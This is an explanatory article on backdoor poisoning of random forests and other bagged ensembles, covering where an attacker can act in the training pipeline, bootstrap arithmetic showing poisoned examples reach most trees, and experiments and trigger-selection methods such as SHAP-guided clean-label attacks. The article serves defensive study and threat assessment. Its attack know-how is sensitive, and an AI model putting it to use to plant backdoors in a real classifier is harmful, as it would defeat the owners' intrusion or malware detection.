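# Backdoor poisoning of bagged ensembles: where the attacker acts and which defences still work

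## Bagging, random forests and backdoors

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "attack" or "benign" to a network connection. A learning procedure builds it from labelled examples. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a classifier so that it gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The classifier behaves normally on other inputs.

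Most backdoor defences target image-recognition neural networks, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Bagged ensembles can also contain backdoors. A bagged ensemble is a group of models, each trained on a random sample of the same data, that vote on the output. The best-known example is the random forest, which is made up of decision trees.

Random forests matter here because tree ensembles are widely used on tabular data (data in rows and columns), as Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani note in *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?* (2026). Random forests can also often rival more complex neural networks in practice, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026). They are also used in intrusion and malware detection. Chizari, Alam and colleagues found in *A Tri-Axis Systematic Literature Review of AI-Powered Cyber Defense* (2026)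 that ensembles and deep learning dominate the most-studied tasks in that field.

### How a decision tree classifies

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input's features, the quantities that describe the input. The input starts at the root, the topmost node. Each internal node compares one feature with a constant, for instance "is the petal length at most 2.6 cm?", and the answer determines which of two branches the input takes. The path ends at a leaf, whose label is the tree's prediction.

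The learning procedure grows the tree from the root. At each node, it searches for the feature and threshold that best separate the labels of the training examples that reach that node, then repeats this on each of the two resulting groups.

Huang, Zhao and Huang (2020), in *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, use a small tree trained on the Iris dataset as a running example. Iris is a classic collection of 150 flowers from three species, with four measurements per flower. The tree has eight paths, listed here with repeated tests on the same feature merged into one range:

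| Path | Petal length (cm) | Petal width (cm) | Sepal width (cm) | Label at the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 2.6 | any | any | setosa |
| 2 | above 2.6, up to 4.95 | up to 1.65 | any | versicolor |
| 3 | above 4.95 | up to 1.55 | any | virginica |
| 4 | above 2.6, up to 4.95 | above 1.65, up to 1.75 | any | virginica |
| 5 | above 4.95 | above 1.55, up to 1.75 | any | versicolor |
| 6 | above 4.85 | above 1.75 | any | virginica |
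| 7 | above 2.6, up to 4.85 | above 1.75 | up to 3.1 | virginica |
| 8 | above 2.6, up to 4.85 | above 1.75 | above 3.1 | versicolor |

A flower with petals 4.5 cm long and 1.5 cm wide takes path 2, so the tree labels it versicolor. The fourth measurement, sepal length, does not affect the label because no node tests it.

Each row of the table is a rule of the form "if these features lie in these ranges, predict this label". The ranges cover every possible flower and never overlap, so exactly one rule applies to each flower.

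### Bagging, random features and the vote

A single tree is easy to read but unstable. Huang and colleagues point out that its structure may change significantly when the training set changes. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, makes use of this instability by training many trees on slightly different data and combining their predictions by vote. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the method in 1996.

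For each tree, the procedure draws a bootstrap sample of N examples at random with replacement from a shared training set of N examples, so some examples can appear several times and others not at all. A given example misses all N draws with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is close to 0.37 for large N. This agrees with Breiman (2001), who says in *Random Forests* that each sample leaves out about a third of the examples. Any one example therefore appears in the samples of roughly 63 trees out of 100.

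Bagging works with any kind of member, and the samples can be smaller than the shared training set. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the sample size as a separate setting, k.

A random forest adds further randomness by choosing the best split at each node from a small random group of features. Breiman tried groups of one feature and groups whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of features. For a 784-pixel image, the logarithmic formula gives groups of ten.

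The extra randomness helps because a vote corrects errors only if the trees make different ones. Breiman expressed this as an upper bound on the forest's error rate:

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²) / s²

Here s is the strength of the trees, the average lead of the right label over the most popular wrong label in the vote, and ρ is the average correlation between trees. Halving the correlation at the same strength halves the bound. Breiman thought the bound was probably loose, and its main use is to show that strength and correlation matter.

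Voting can greatly reduce error. In Breiman's test on images of handwritten zip-code digits, individual trees misclassified 20.6 percent of the examples left out of their own samples, while the vote of 200 trees misclassified 6.3 percent of a separate test set.

Counting the vote is simple. Each tree T₁, …, Tₙ casts one vote for the label at the leaf that the input reaches, and the forest returns the label with the most votes:

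M(x) = the label y for which the number of trees with Tᵢ(x) = y is largest

This is usually called majority vote, although with three or more labels the winner may have less than half of the votes. In a forest of 101 trees, for example, the first label wins with a split of 40, 35 and 26 votes. The vote margin is the gap between the winner and the runner-up, here five votes. A label with 51 votes wins however the other 50 trees vote, so anyone who can control the votes of 51 trees on some input can control the forest's prediction for that input.

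### What makes a backdoor different from other attacks

To specify a backdoor, an attacker chooses a trigger and a target label y, which every input with the trigger should receive. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in tabular data, writes T(x) for an input x with the trigger inserted. A classifier F has a perfect backdoor if F(T(x)) = y for every x. The paper gives this definition for neural networks, but it does not depend on how F works inside.

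The earliest backdoor poisoning attack that NIST lists, BadNets from 2017, used a small patch on an image as its trigger. Huang and colleagues also mention physical objects as triggers, such as glasses that fool a face recogniser. In a table of network connections, a trigger could be a specific combination of packet size and connection time.

The attacker plants the backdoor before the classifier is deployed, through the training data, the training code or the finished model. After deployment, someone has to present an input containing the trigger to activate it.

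Other attacks on classifiers lack one of these steps. Poisoning means interfering with training, and much of it involves no trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds that don't use one. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker manipulates training data to make the model wrong on as many ordinary inputs as possible. NIST classes such attacks as availability poisoning and says that the usual performance measures tend to reveal them because they degrade the classifier so much. Targeted poisoning causes errors on a few particular inputs chosen in advance, which reach the classifier unaltered. A backdoor, by contrast, works on inputs that the attacker had never seen when planting it.

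In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input until an honestly trained classifier gets it wrong, without interfering with training. The attack exploits mistakes the classifier already makes, and the attacker typically has to search for an alteration that works on each input. An attacker with a backdoor knows beforehand which alteration will work, because the classifier has learned to respond to it.

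### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger to which the classifier assigns the target label. An attacker wants both to be high. Low clean accuracy would make the owner suspicious or lead them to discard the model.

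Definitions of the attack success rate vary slightly. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) leaves out test inputs whose true label is already the target label. Without that exclusion, if the target were the digit 8 and a tenth of the test images were 8s, a perfectly accurate classifier that ignored the trigger would still score 10 percent. Huang and colleagues insert the trigger into every test input and count them all. They count an attack as successful only at a rate of 100 percent, where the two definitions agree.

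This made-up example shows why testers need to measure the two numbers separately. Three forests each classify 1,000 network connections, 500 of them attacks and 500 benign. The tester then inserts the trigger into the 500 attacks and counts how many each forest labels benign, the target label.

| Forest | Correct on 1,000 ordinary connections | Clean accuracy | Triggered attacks labelled benign | Attack success rate |
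|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 960 | 96% | 20 of 500 | 4% |
| Backdoor | 960 | 96% | 500 of 500 | 100% |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | 700 | 70% | 150 of 500 | 30% |

An owner who checked only clean accuracy would see the same figure for the second forest as for the first. The test that produces the 96 percent contains no triggered connections, so the forest's behaviour on them cannot affect the result. A larger test set without triggered connections would not help. The same test would expose the third forest at once. Its 30 percent success rate reflects general inaccuracy, since it mislabels just as many attacks without the trigger.

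A backdoor can reduce clean accuracy if ordinary inputs contain the trigger. NIST's glossary therefore says that a trigger must be rare in normal operation. If one ordinary input in 1,000 fits the trigger, and the classifier is otherwise unchanged, the backdoor lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In most tests, a difference of that size would be indistinguishable from noise.

### A backdoor written as a rule

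Huang and colleagues write a backdoor in the same form as a path in a tree. Let G be the set of features that make up the trigger. For each feature fᵢ in G, the attacker picks a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value uᵢ. With y as the target label, the rule is:

if lᵢ ≤ fᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every feature i in G, then answer y

The rule applies regardless of the values of features outside G. To insert the trigger into an input, the attacker moves each feature in G that falls outside its range to the nearest permitted value and leaves all other features unchanged.

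The image example uses MNIST, a standard collection of grey-scale handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The trigger is a white patch of four pixels near the bottom right corner. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the rule assigns the label 8 whenever all four pixels lie between 1 − ε and 1, for some small ε, regardless of the other 780 pixels. A person would still read a 3 with the patch as a 3, but a classifier that follows the rule labels every digit with the patch as 8.

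Rules of this form can be harmless. A hospital might want to build expert knowledge into a diagnostic forest, or an engineer might require that all inputs very close to a known example receive its label. Huang and colleagues use the same mathematics for these cases and for backdoors. A single rule of this form can only describe a trigger with fixed features and fixed ranges, so it cannot capture the triggers NIST also lists that change position or adapt to the input.

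For the Iris flowers, Huang and colleagues use this rule:

if sepal width = 2.5 and petal width = 0.7, then answer versicolor

Each range is now a single value in centimetres. They introduce it as expert knowledge, but it works equally well as a small model of a backdoor, with the two measurements as the trigger and versicolor as the target label. The trigger is suitably rare, because no flower in the Iris data has a petal width of 0.7 cm, which falls between the widest setosa petals and the narrowest versicolor ones.

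In the table of paths, a petal width of 0.7 rules out paths 4 to 8, so a flower with the trigger must take path 1, 2 or 3, depending on its petal length. Path 2 already ends in versicolor, as the rule requires, but path 1 ends in setosa and path 3 in virginica. The original tree therefore does not follow the rule for flowers with short or long petals.

Suppose a virginica flower has petals 5.5 cm long and 2.0 cm wide. It takes path 6, and the tree labels it correctly. Inserting the trigger cuts the petal width to 0.7 cm and moves the flower to path 3, which also ends in virginica. An attacker therefore has to change what happens on paths 1 and 3. Relabelling both leaves as versicolor would satisfy the rule, but only path 1 ends in setosa, so the tree would misclassify every setosa flower, which would greatly reduce its clean accuracy. The attacker instead has to separate the triggered flowers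 from the ordinary ones on the same path, either by adding training examples or by editing the tree itself.

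## Working out what the attacker can reach

Adding training examples and editing a tree require different kinds of access. A company that submits files to a malware-sharing service can add training examples but may never see the forest trained on them, while a supplier of ready-made models can edit every tree without having any training data. Judging whether a forest could carry a backdoor therefore requires knowing who can reach each part of the training pipeline and what they can do there.

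### Five points of access

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a bagged ensemble at five points. For a random forest, each requires the following:

| Point of access | What the attacker must read | What the attacker must write | Must the attacker force retraining? | Who is in that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training set | The format of the data; some typical examples help | Examples in the shared training set, and sometimes their labels | No, but the owner has to train the forest afterwards | A contributor to a data feed, a labeller, anyone who can edit the database |
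| Individual bootstrap samples | The trees, and the training examples that follow each path | Examples in the samples of chosen trees | Yes, possibly several times per tree | Someone inside the training system, an outsourced trainer |
| Learning procedure and its random choices | The training code | The code, a library it uses, or the source of random numbers | No, if the change is in place before training | The author of a library, someone inside the training system, an outsourced trainer |
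| Finished trees | The nodes and leaves | The nodes and leaves of enough trees to win the vote | No | An outsourced trainer, a model supplier, anyone who can overwrite the model file |
| Vote count | The code that combines the trees' outputs | That code | No | A supplier of prediction software, whoever hosts the deployed forest |

The shared training set is the easiest of these to reach from outside. Poisoned training data alone was enough to produce attack success rates between 99 and 100 percent in the random forests tested in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026). In *Mithridates* (2023), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that the attacker controls part of a dataset the owner collected from many users, for instance by scraping social media. They expect the attacker's effort to grow roughly in proportion to the number of poisoned examples, because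 the attacker has to create accounts and get past moderators.

A contributor doesn't need to force retraining if the owner retrains anyway. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes attacks on two services that kept updating their models with new submissions. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter into letting later malicious emails through. Someone also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that it would misclassify that family. These cases show that outsiders can poison a working system, but neither description mentions a trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2023 that there were no publicly known backdoor attacks on production models.

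Contributors may also not control the labels. On malware platforms, they upload the files, but anti-virus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) therefore treats control of features and control of labels as separate from each other and from what the attacker knows about the features, the model and the training data. An attack without control of the labels is called a clean-label attack and typically needs more poisoned examples.

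Individual bootstrap samples can be hard to alter even from inside the training system, because a sample may not exist as a separate set of data. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, the function that fits a tree also draws its sample, and it weights each row of the shared training set by the number of times it drew that row. No file holds the sample, so an attacker who wanted to add an example to one tree alone would need enough control of the training code to change the function or run a modified copy of it. The attacker would not need that control in a system that saved each sample to disk before fitting the tree.

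Reading the samples is much easier. Each tree stores its random seed, the number that determines its random choices, and the library can redraw the sample from that seed. Anyone with both the forest and the training set can work out which examples each tree learned from.

Knowing the seed before training would help the attacker even more. The row numbers in a sample depend only on the seed, the number of rows and the sample size. A contributor who knew all three, and could choose which rows their examples occupied, could calculate which trees would draw those examples. The owner can prevent this by shuffling the rows into a secret order before training.

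An attacker who can reach the learning procedure can change the training code, a library or the random number generator. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in two kinds of model, neither of them a forest, by tampering only with the random numbers.

A backdoor in the vote count leaves every tree intact. A few lines of code could check each input for the trigger and return the target label whatever the trees predict, and inspecting the trees would not reveal it. This is closer to ordinary software tampering than to poisoning, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to conventional cybersecurity. The distinction is less clear in practice, since scikit-learn keeps its code for fitting forests and for combining their outputs in the same module, so one altered file could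 affect both.

The number of trees an attacker needs also depends on how the code combines their outputs. Scikit-learn averages the trees' outputs instead of counting votes, and a tree's output is the share of each label at the leaf. Suppose an attacker has altered 51 of 101 trees, and each gives the target label 60 percent and the true label 40 percent. If the other 50 trees are certain of the true label, the target label wins a simple vote by 51 to 50. Averaging gives the target label about 30 percent and the true label about 70 percent, so the attack fails. The two methods agree when every leaf contains a single label, as is common in fully grown trees.

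### The black-box and white-box attackers of Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues describe two attackers, whom they call operators. In the black-box setting, the operator can look at the trained model but "has no access to the training algorithm". In the white-box setting, the operator can access and modify the trees directly.

To plant a backdoor, the black-box operator inspects a tree, looks up which training examples follow certain paths, adds altered copies of some of them and has the tree rebuilt, often more than once. An outsider who can only submit inputs and see the answers, as "black-box" suggests, could not do this.

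In a random forest, the operator does this after the bootstrap step, when each tree already has its allotted training data. A majority of trees is enough, so a forest of 101 trees requires work on 51. For those trees, the operator needs to be able to:

- view the tree after every rebuild
- read the training examples in its sample
- add examples to that sample and no other
- order a rebuild of that tree alone
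- keep the sample fixed between rebuilds

The last item is easy to overlook. If the system drew a new sample of the usual size before each rebuild, each added example would have about a 37 percent chance of being left out of that sample.

Huang and colleagues call the method essentially one of data augmentation or poisoning. A contributor to a data feed could almost carry it out against a single tree trained on the whole training set. If the owner published the tree and retrained it every week, the contributor could study each version and submit new examples in response, although the method also requires reading the existing training data. In a forest, the same contributor could not choose which trees received the examples. The success of the black-box method on forests therefore does not show what someone with access only to the shared training set can achieve.

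The white-box method takes the trees and the backdoor rule as inputs, without using training data or rebuilding any trees. A model supplier who has never seen the training data could therefore carry out the white-box attack but not the black-box one. The white-box attacker has more control over the result because they write the nodes themselves, while the black-box attacker relies on the learning algorithm to produce suitable ones.

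An outsourced trainer has enough access to use either method. Someone who could use only the black-box method is harder to think of, but one example might be an employee who manages training jobs through a control panel that lets them edit each tree's data and restart its job, but not change the code or the finished trees.

Neither operator alters the shared training set. For this reason, Huang and colleagues assume in one of their defences that the defender has an untainted training set. The assumption fails if a contributor poisoned the data before bootstrap sampling.

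### Other uses of "black-box" and "white-box"

Most writers on attacks use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to submit queries. "Gray-box" covers everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the model but not the training data. Huang and colleagues' black-box operator sees both the trees and the training data, and so would be close to the white-box end of this scale.

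*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) also uses "white-box" to describe what the attacker knows. Its attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, but can change only a limited number of labels in the shared training set, for example by setting up a mailbox and reporting spam as legitimate mail. This white-box attacker can alter far less than Huang and colleagues' black-box operator, who can write to individual samples and order rebuilds.

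Their experiments do show that knowledge of the training process can make the same kind of tampering more harmful. On Musk2, one of their four datasets, an untampered forest had an F1 score of 0.88. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases.) The best attack that used no such knowledge reduced the score to 0.49, while one of the white-box attacks reduced it to 0.34. However, the attacks were meant to make the forests generally inaccurate, and the forests had no bootstrap sampling, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about backdoors in bagged forests.

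Goldwasser and colleagues use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe the person looking for a backdoor. Their black-box inspector can only query the classifier, while their white-box inspector receives a complete description of it. They warn in a footnote that the terms do not describe the attacker's power.

This difference affects how worrying a result is. An attack that needs white-box knowledge is a threat only from people who have it. A backdoor that a white-box inspector cannot detect is more worrying than one hidden only from a black-box inspector, because even full access to the model does not help the inspector find it.

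"Black-box" and "white-box" can also describe what the person calculating a guarantee against poisoning knows about the ensemble's members. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calls such a guarantee, or certificate, black-box if it assumes that one changed label can flip a member's vote, and white-box if it uses the number of label changes needed to flip each member's vote.

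A reader can't tell from "white-box" or "black-box" alone what an attacker can alter. When a defence is said to work "in the black-box setting", a forest's owner has to check whether the restriction applies to the attacker, the inspector or the certifier.

### Full control, partial control and the NIST taxonomy

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) classifies attackers by their control over training. It uses "white-box" and "black-box" only for the defender's access to the model.

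Under full control, the attacker trains the model and chooses the data, labels, learning algorithm and settings. The customer can examine only the finished model and its inputs. Under partial control, someone else trains the model, and the attacker interferes with data collection and perhaps labelling. The honest trainer can also search the training set for poisoned examples. Wrong labels are easy to spot, so an attacker who expects such a search has a reason to leave the labels unchanged.

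According to Guo and colleagues, the training set can be checked only when the attacker has partial control of training. A customer who supplied the data to a dishonest trainer could still search their own copy, but wouldn't find any poisoned examples the trainer added later.

The scheme was designed for neural networks, and some attackers of forests do not fit it. Guo and colleagues leave out attacks that change a network's weights directly, and the equivalent for a forest is editing finished trees. Huang and colleagues' black-box operator falls between the two categories because it has more access than someone who interferes with data collection but does not control the learning algorithm.

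The current NIST taxonomy, published in March 2025, is more detailed. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

- **Training data control:** inserting or modifying training examples.
- **Label limit:** a restriction, under which the attacker cannot set the labels of the poisoned examples.
- **Source code control:** changing the learning algorithm's code, including its random number generator and third-party libraries.
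- **Model control:** changing the model's parameters.
- **Testing data control:** altering the inputs to the deployed model.
- **Query access:** submitting inputs and receiving predictions.

The two schemes correspond to the five points of access as follows:

| Point of access | Guo and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training set | Partial control | Training data control, with or without a label limit |
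| Individual bootstrap samples | Full control if the attacker is the trainer; otherwise no clear category | Training data control |
| Learning procedure | Full control | Source code control |
| Finished trees | Set aside | Model control |
| Vote count | Not covered | Source code control if the attacker changes the library; attacks on the platform are outside the taxonomy |

The main shortcoming of the NIST list for forests is that it treats control of the shared training set and control of the bootstrap samples as one capability, training data control. An example added to the shared training set reaches about 63 percent of the trees, chosen at random, whereas an attacker who can add it to a single bootstrap sample can choose which tree it reaches. *CatBack* doesn't make this distinction either, since it divides backdoor attacks on tabular data into data poisoning, code poisoning and model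 poisoning.

In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and testing data. A review of the training pipeline could miss the second requirement. Anyone who can send traffic may be able to insert the trigger if the forest classifies network traffic, but very few people could if it reads measurements from a sealed laboratory instrument.

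### Placing an attacker

An assessor can place a possible attacker by asking:

1. Who can add examples to the shared training set or change their labels?
2. Who runs the training, and who can change its code, its libraries or its random seed?
3. Can anyone alter the samples of individual trees and have those trees rebuilt?
4. Who can overwrite the finished trees before or during their use?
5. Who supplies and runs the code that combines the trees' outputs?
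6. Who can get a trigger into an input once the forest is in use?
7. Which copy of the training data was beyond this attacker's reach?

A hypothetical port authority wants a forest to label network connections as attacks or benign. It collects 200,000 connections, 180,000 from its own network and 20,000 from a feed shared with other ports. Its own analysts label them all. The authority keeps the original dataset and sends a copy to a contractor, who trains 101 trees with scikit-learn and returns a model file. The authority runs the forest on its own computers, with its own installation of the library.

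The contractor has full control in Guo and colleagues' sense. It can poison its copy of the training set, alter individual samples, change the learning procedure or edit the finished trees. It could use either of Huang and colleagues' methods, and the white-box one would be less work because it involves no retraining.

The vote count is out of the contractor's reach only if the model file contains nothing but data. People often save scikit-learn models in Python's pickle format, which can run code when someone loads the file. Malicious code in the file could change how the authority's own software combines the outputs.

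The other ports can reach only the shared training set, and together they supply a tenth of it. They choose the features of the connections they submit, but the authority's analysts choose the labels. This is partial control, which in NIST's terms is training data control with a label limit. A port cannot choose which trees learn from its examples unless it knows the seed and the order of the rows.

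The assessment should also cover the authority's own staff. An analyst could mislabel connections in the shared training set. An administrator who can overwrite the model file is a white-box attacker in Huang and colleagues' sense, even without access to the training data. Any of these people could easily activate a backdoor by sending a connection with the trigger to the port's network from outside.

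A defence against the contractor can treat the original dataset as an untainted training set, because the contractor only ever had a copy. The other ports or the analysts could have altered the original before the authority made that copy, so a defence against them cannot assume it is untainted.

The authority could also use the original to check the contractor's work. It would specify the seed, the settings and the library version in advance, train a second forest itself and compare the trees. If the contractor could choose the seed, it could try many and keep the one that best suited an attack. The check works if the authority is only buying computing time. Goldwasser and colleagues note that verification is considerably harder when the provider also supplies expertise. If the contractor chose the settings here, the authority would only be repeating those choices. In either case, the comparison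 would not detect poisoned connections from the shared feed, because both forests would have learned from them.

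## Poisoned data in the shared training set, before the bootstrap

Bagging with bootstrap samples of the usual size does not limit the damage from poisoned examples in the shared training set. The contributor cannot choose which trees receive these examples, but random sampling leaves the proportion of poison roughly unchanged.

### How much poison reaches each tree

Suppose the shared training set holds n examples, r of them poisoned. Each of the n draws for a bootstrap sample picks a poisoned example with probability r/n, so a sample contains n × r/n = r poisoned draws on average, as many as the shared training set. The sample leaves out about a third of both the poisoned and the clean examples, but repeated draws of the remaining examples keep the average count of each type the same.

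A sample contains no poisoned example with probability (1 − r/n)^n, which is close to e^(−r) when n is large. The probability of at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − r/n)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−r)

The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so five poisoned examples end up in the bootstrap sample of almost every tree whether the shared training set holds ten thousand examples or ten million.

| Poisoned examples in the shared training set | Chance that a given sample contains at least one | Expected number of trees affected, out of 101 |
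|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 64 |
| 2 | 86.5% | 87 |
| 3 | 95.0% | 96 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 100 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 101 |

Even a single poisoned example will usually appear in a majority of the bootstrap samples. With 101 samples, the chance that it appears in fewer than 51 is about 0.3 percent.

Larger amounts of poison also spread evenly across the trees. If 200 of the port authority's 200,000 connections are poisoned, each bootstrap sample contains an average of 200 poisoned draws, with a standard deviation of about 14, so almost every tree gets between 160 and 240.

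Receiving a poisoned example is not the same as learning the trigger. A tree might separate a single odd example from its neighbours by testing some feature unrelated to the trigger. The arithmetic shows that bagging does not keep the poison away from the trees, but only experiments can show how much poison they need. (Much smaller samples, or disjoint parts of the data, do change the arithmetic, as "Training an ensemble that tolerates a bounded number of poisoned examples" explains.)

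### A forest trained on stamped images

Khan and Abusaqer ran a simple version of this attack in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from MNIST, and the same numbers from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They picked 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training images at random from classes other than 0, stamped a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom right corner of each, and changed the label to 0. They then trained a random forest of 100 trees on the resulting training set.

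They measured attack success on stamped test images whose true class was not 0. In a separate experiment with no trigger, they gave the same shares of training images a random wrong label. The forest's results were:

| Dataset | Share of training images altered | Clean accuracy after random label flipping | Clean accuracy after backdoor poisoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 94.75% | 94.75% | – |
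| MNIST | 5% | 94.20% | 94.80% | 100% |
| MNIST | 10% | 94.40% | 94.45% | 100% |
| MNIST | 20% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | none | 84.55% | 84.55% | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 83.85% | 84.55% | 99.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 83.95% | 83.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 84.35% | 84.45% | 100% |

With 2,000 test images, a difference of 0.05 percentage points is a single image. The backdoor never lowered the forest's clean accuracy by more than 0.7 points, and at its least successful the attack failed on only 14 of 1,800 stamped images.

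Khan and Abusaqer also trained two single models, a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine. The forest's attack success rate was the highest of the three in five of the six settings and one image below the support vector machine's in the sixth, so voting did not seem to protect it against backdoors. The forest did have an advantage under random label flipping. With 20 percent of the MNIST labels wrong, it lost 0.75 points of accuracy, while logistic regression lost 7.05.

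The lowest poisoning rate tested was 5 percent, or 400 stamped images in the training set, so the experiment does not show how little poison would have been enough. The trigger was also easy to learn, since the corner of an MNIST image is almost always black. Khan and Abusaqer used one fixed random seed throughout.

### Why the votes fail together

Random label flipping and backdoor poisoning both put wrong labels into every tree's sample, but the wrong labels relate to the features differently in each.

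When Khan and Abusaqer flipped 20 percent of the labels, about 80 percent of the images of a 7 kept the label 7. The rest were spread over nine wrong labels, at roughly 2 percent each. A tree that memorises a flipped image will mislabel some inputs close to it. Another tree, with a different sample and different splits, will mislabel other inputs or choose another wrong label, so the wrong votes are scattered and the right label still gets the most votes.

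With the backdoor, every stamped training image carries the label 0, so each tree that picks up on the stamp learns to associate it with that label. In Breiman's terms, the trees' errors on stamped inputs are highly correlated.

Voting can strengthen a backdoor because it amplifies whichever label each tree is more likely to choose. The attacker only has to make that the target label for triggered inputs. In an idealised forest of 101 trees with two labels, where each tree errs independently with probability 30 percent, the chance of a wrong majority is about 1 in 77,000. If the poison has taught the trees the trigger imperfectly, so that each independently gives a triggered input the target label with probability 60 percent, the forest gives that label about 98 percent of the time.

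Attackers can expect the same poison to work on quite different models. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes this property of backdoor poisoning as desirable for attackers because they don't need to know which model the victim will train. The trees of one forest are far more alike than that, since they share a learning procedure and a source of data. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) similarly warns that, for evasion attacks on intrusion detectors, an ensemble does not guarantee robustness if its members share weaknesses.

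However, scattered errors do not always cancel. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2022) found that random label flipping could significantly harm an ordinary random forest on tabular data with two labels. Having only two labels probably contributes, since every wrong vote goes to the same wrong label. If 40 percent of the labels are wrong, the right label leads by only 60 to 40, whereas with ten labels it would lead each wrong one by 60 to about 4. The forest's stability in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment therefore does not show that random forests in general withstand mislabelled data.

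Anisetti and colleagues also altered features at random while leaving the labels correct, for example by setting chosen features to zero. This had almost no effect on their forests. A backdoor needs a pattern that occurs together with the target label. Setting the same feature to zero in many rows creates a consistent pattern, much like a trigger, but a tree learns nothing from it if those rows keep a normal mixture of labels.

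### Why random feature choice gives little protection

A tree can test only a random group of features at each split, which might seem to keep the trigger pixels out of some trees.

Khan and Abusaqer specify scikit-learn and 100 trees but no other settings for the forest. The library's usual default is to try the square root of the number of features, which for 784 pixels is 28. Assuming that they used it, the chance that a split's group includes at least one of the nine trigger pixels is:

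1 − (756/784) × (755/783) × … × (748/776) ≈ 0.28

Roughly 72 percent of splits therefore cannot use the trigger. But an image passes through many splits on its way to a leaf, and each split uses a new random group of pixels. Over five splits, the chance that a trigger pixel is available at least once is 81 percent, and over ten it is 96 percent. The logarithmic rule that Breiman tried, with groups of ten pixels, would lower these figures to 44 and 69 percent.

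A trigger pixel also has to beat the other pixels in the group. Scikit-learn normally compares splits by Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the labels at a node. It is 0 when all examples at the node have the same label. Consider a node with 95 ordinary 7s and 5 stamped 7s labelled 0:

impurity = 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.095

Splitting on any of the nine trigger pixels separates the stamped images from the others and reduces the impurity to 0, the lowest possible value. Near the root, where all ten digits are mixed, the tree may instead choose a pixel that separates several digits. It can still split on a trigger pixel lower down. By default the library keeps splitting until each leaf contains a single label, so the tree must eventually separate the stamped 7s from the ordinary ones.

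A smaller trigger is available at fewer splits. A one-pixel trigger would be available at only 3.6 percent of them, and the chance that it is available at least once in ten splits is about 30 percent. In a table with 16 features, the square-root rule gives groups of four, so even a one-feature trigger is available at a quarter of splits.

An attacker who expects random feature selection can build redundancy into the trigger. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) describes such an attack on an ensemble of text classifiers that each use a random subset of the words. The attacker poisoned 10 percent of the training sentences, inserting ten trigger words into each so that at least one would remain after masking. At test time, the attacker inserted three trigger words.

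### When the attacker cannot choose the labels

Khan and Abusaqer's attacker changed the labels. Severi and colleagues instead tested clean-label attacks on malware detectors in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. Their attacker inserted the trigger into harmless training files, which kept their correct label, and later into malware.

A tree is less likely to split on the trigger when the poisoned samples are correctly labelled. A 7 stamped with the trigger and labelled 0 conflicts with the ordinary 7s around it, so the tree must split further to separate them. A correctly labelled benign file with the trigger may already fall into a benign leaf, where no further split is needed. The attacker therefore has to build the trigger from features that the trees will use anyway.

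Severi and colleagues found such features with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output for one input into a contribution from each feature. In their most effective attack, they added up the absolute contributions of each feature over the whole dataset and picked the features with the largest totals. For each of these they then chose the value v with the lowest score:

score(v) = 1/c + Σ|S|

Here c is the number of times the value occurs, and the sum is over its contribution S at each occurrence. A value with a low score is common but is a weak indicator of whether a file is malicious, so a moderate number of poisoned files can shift its association towards "benign".

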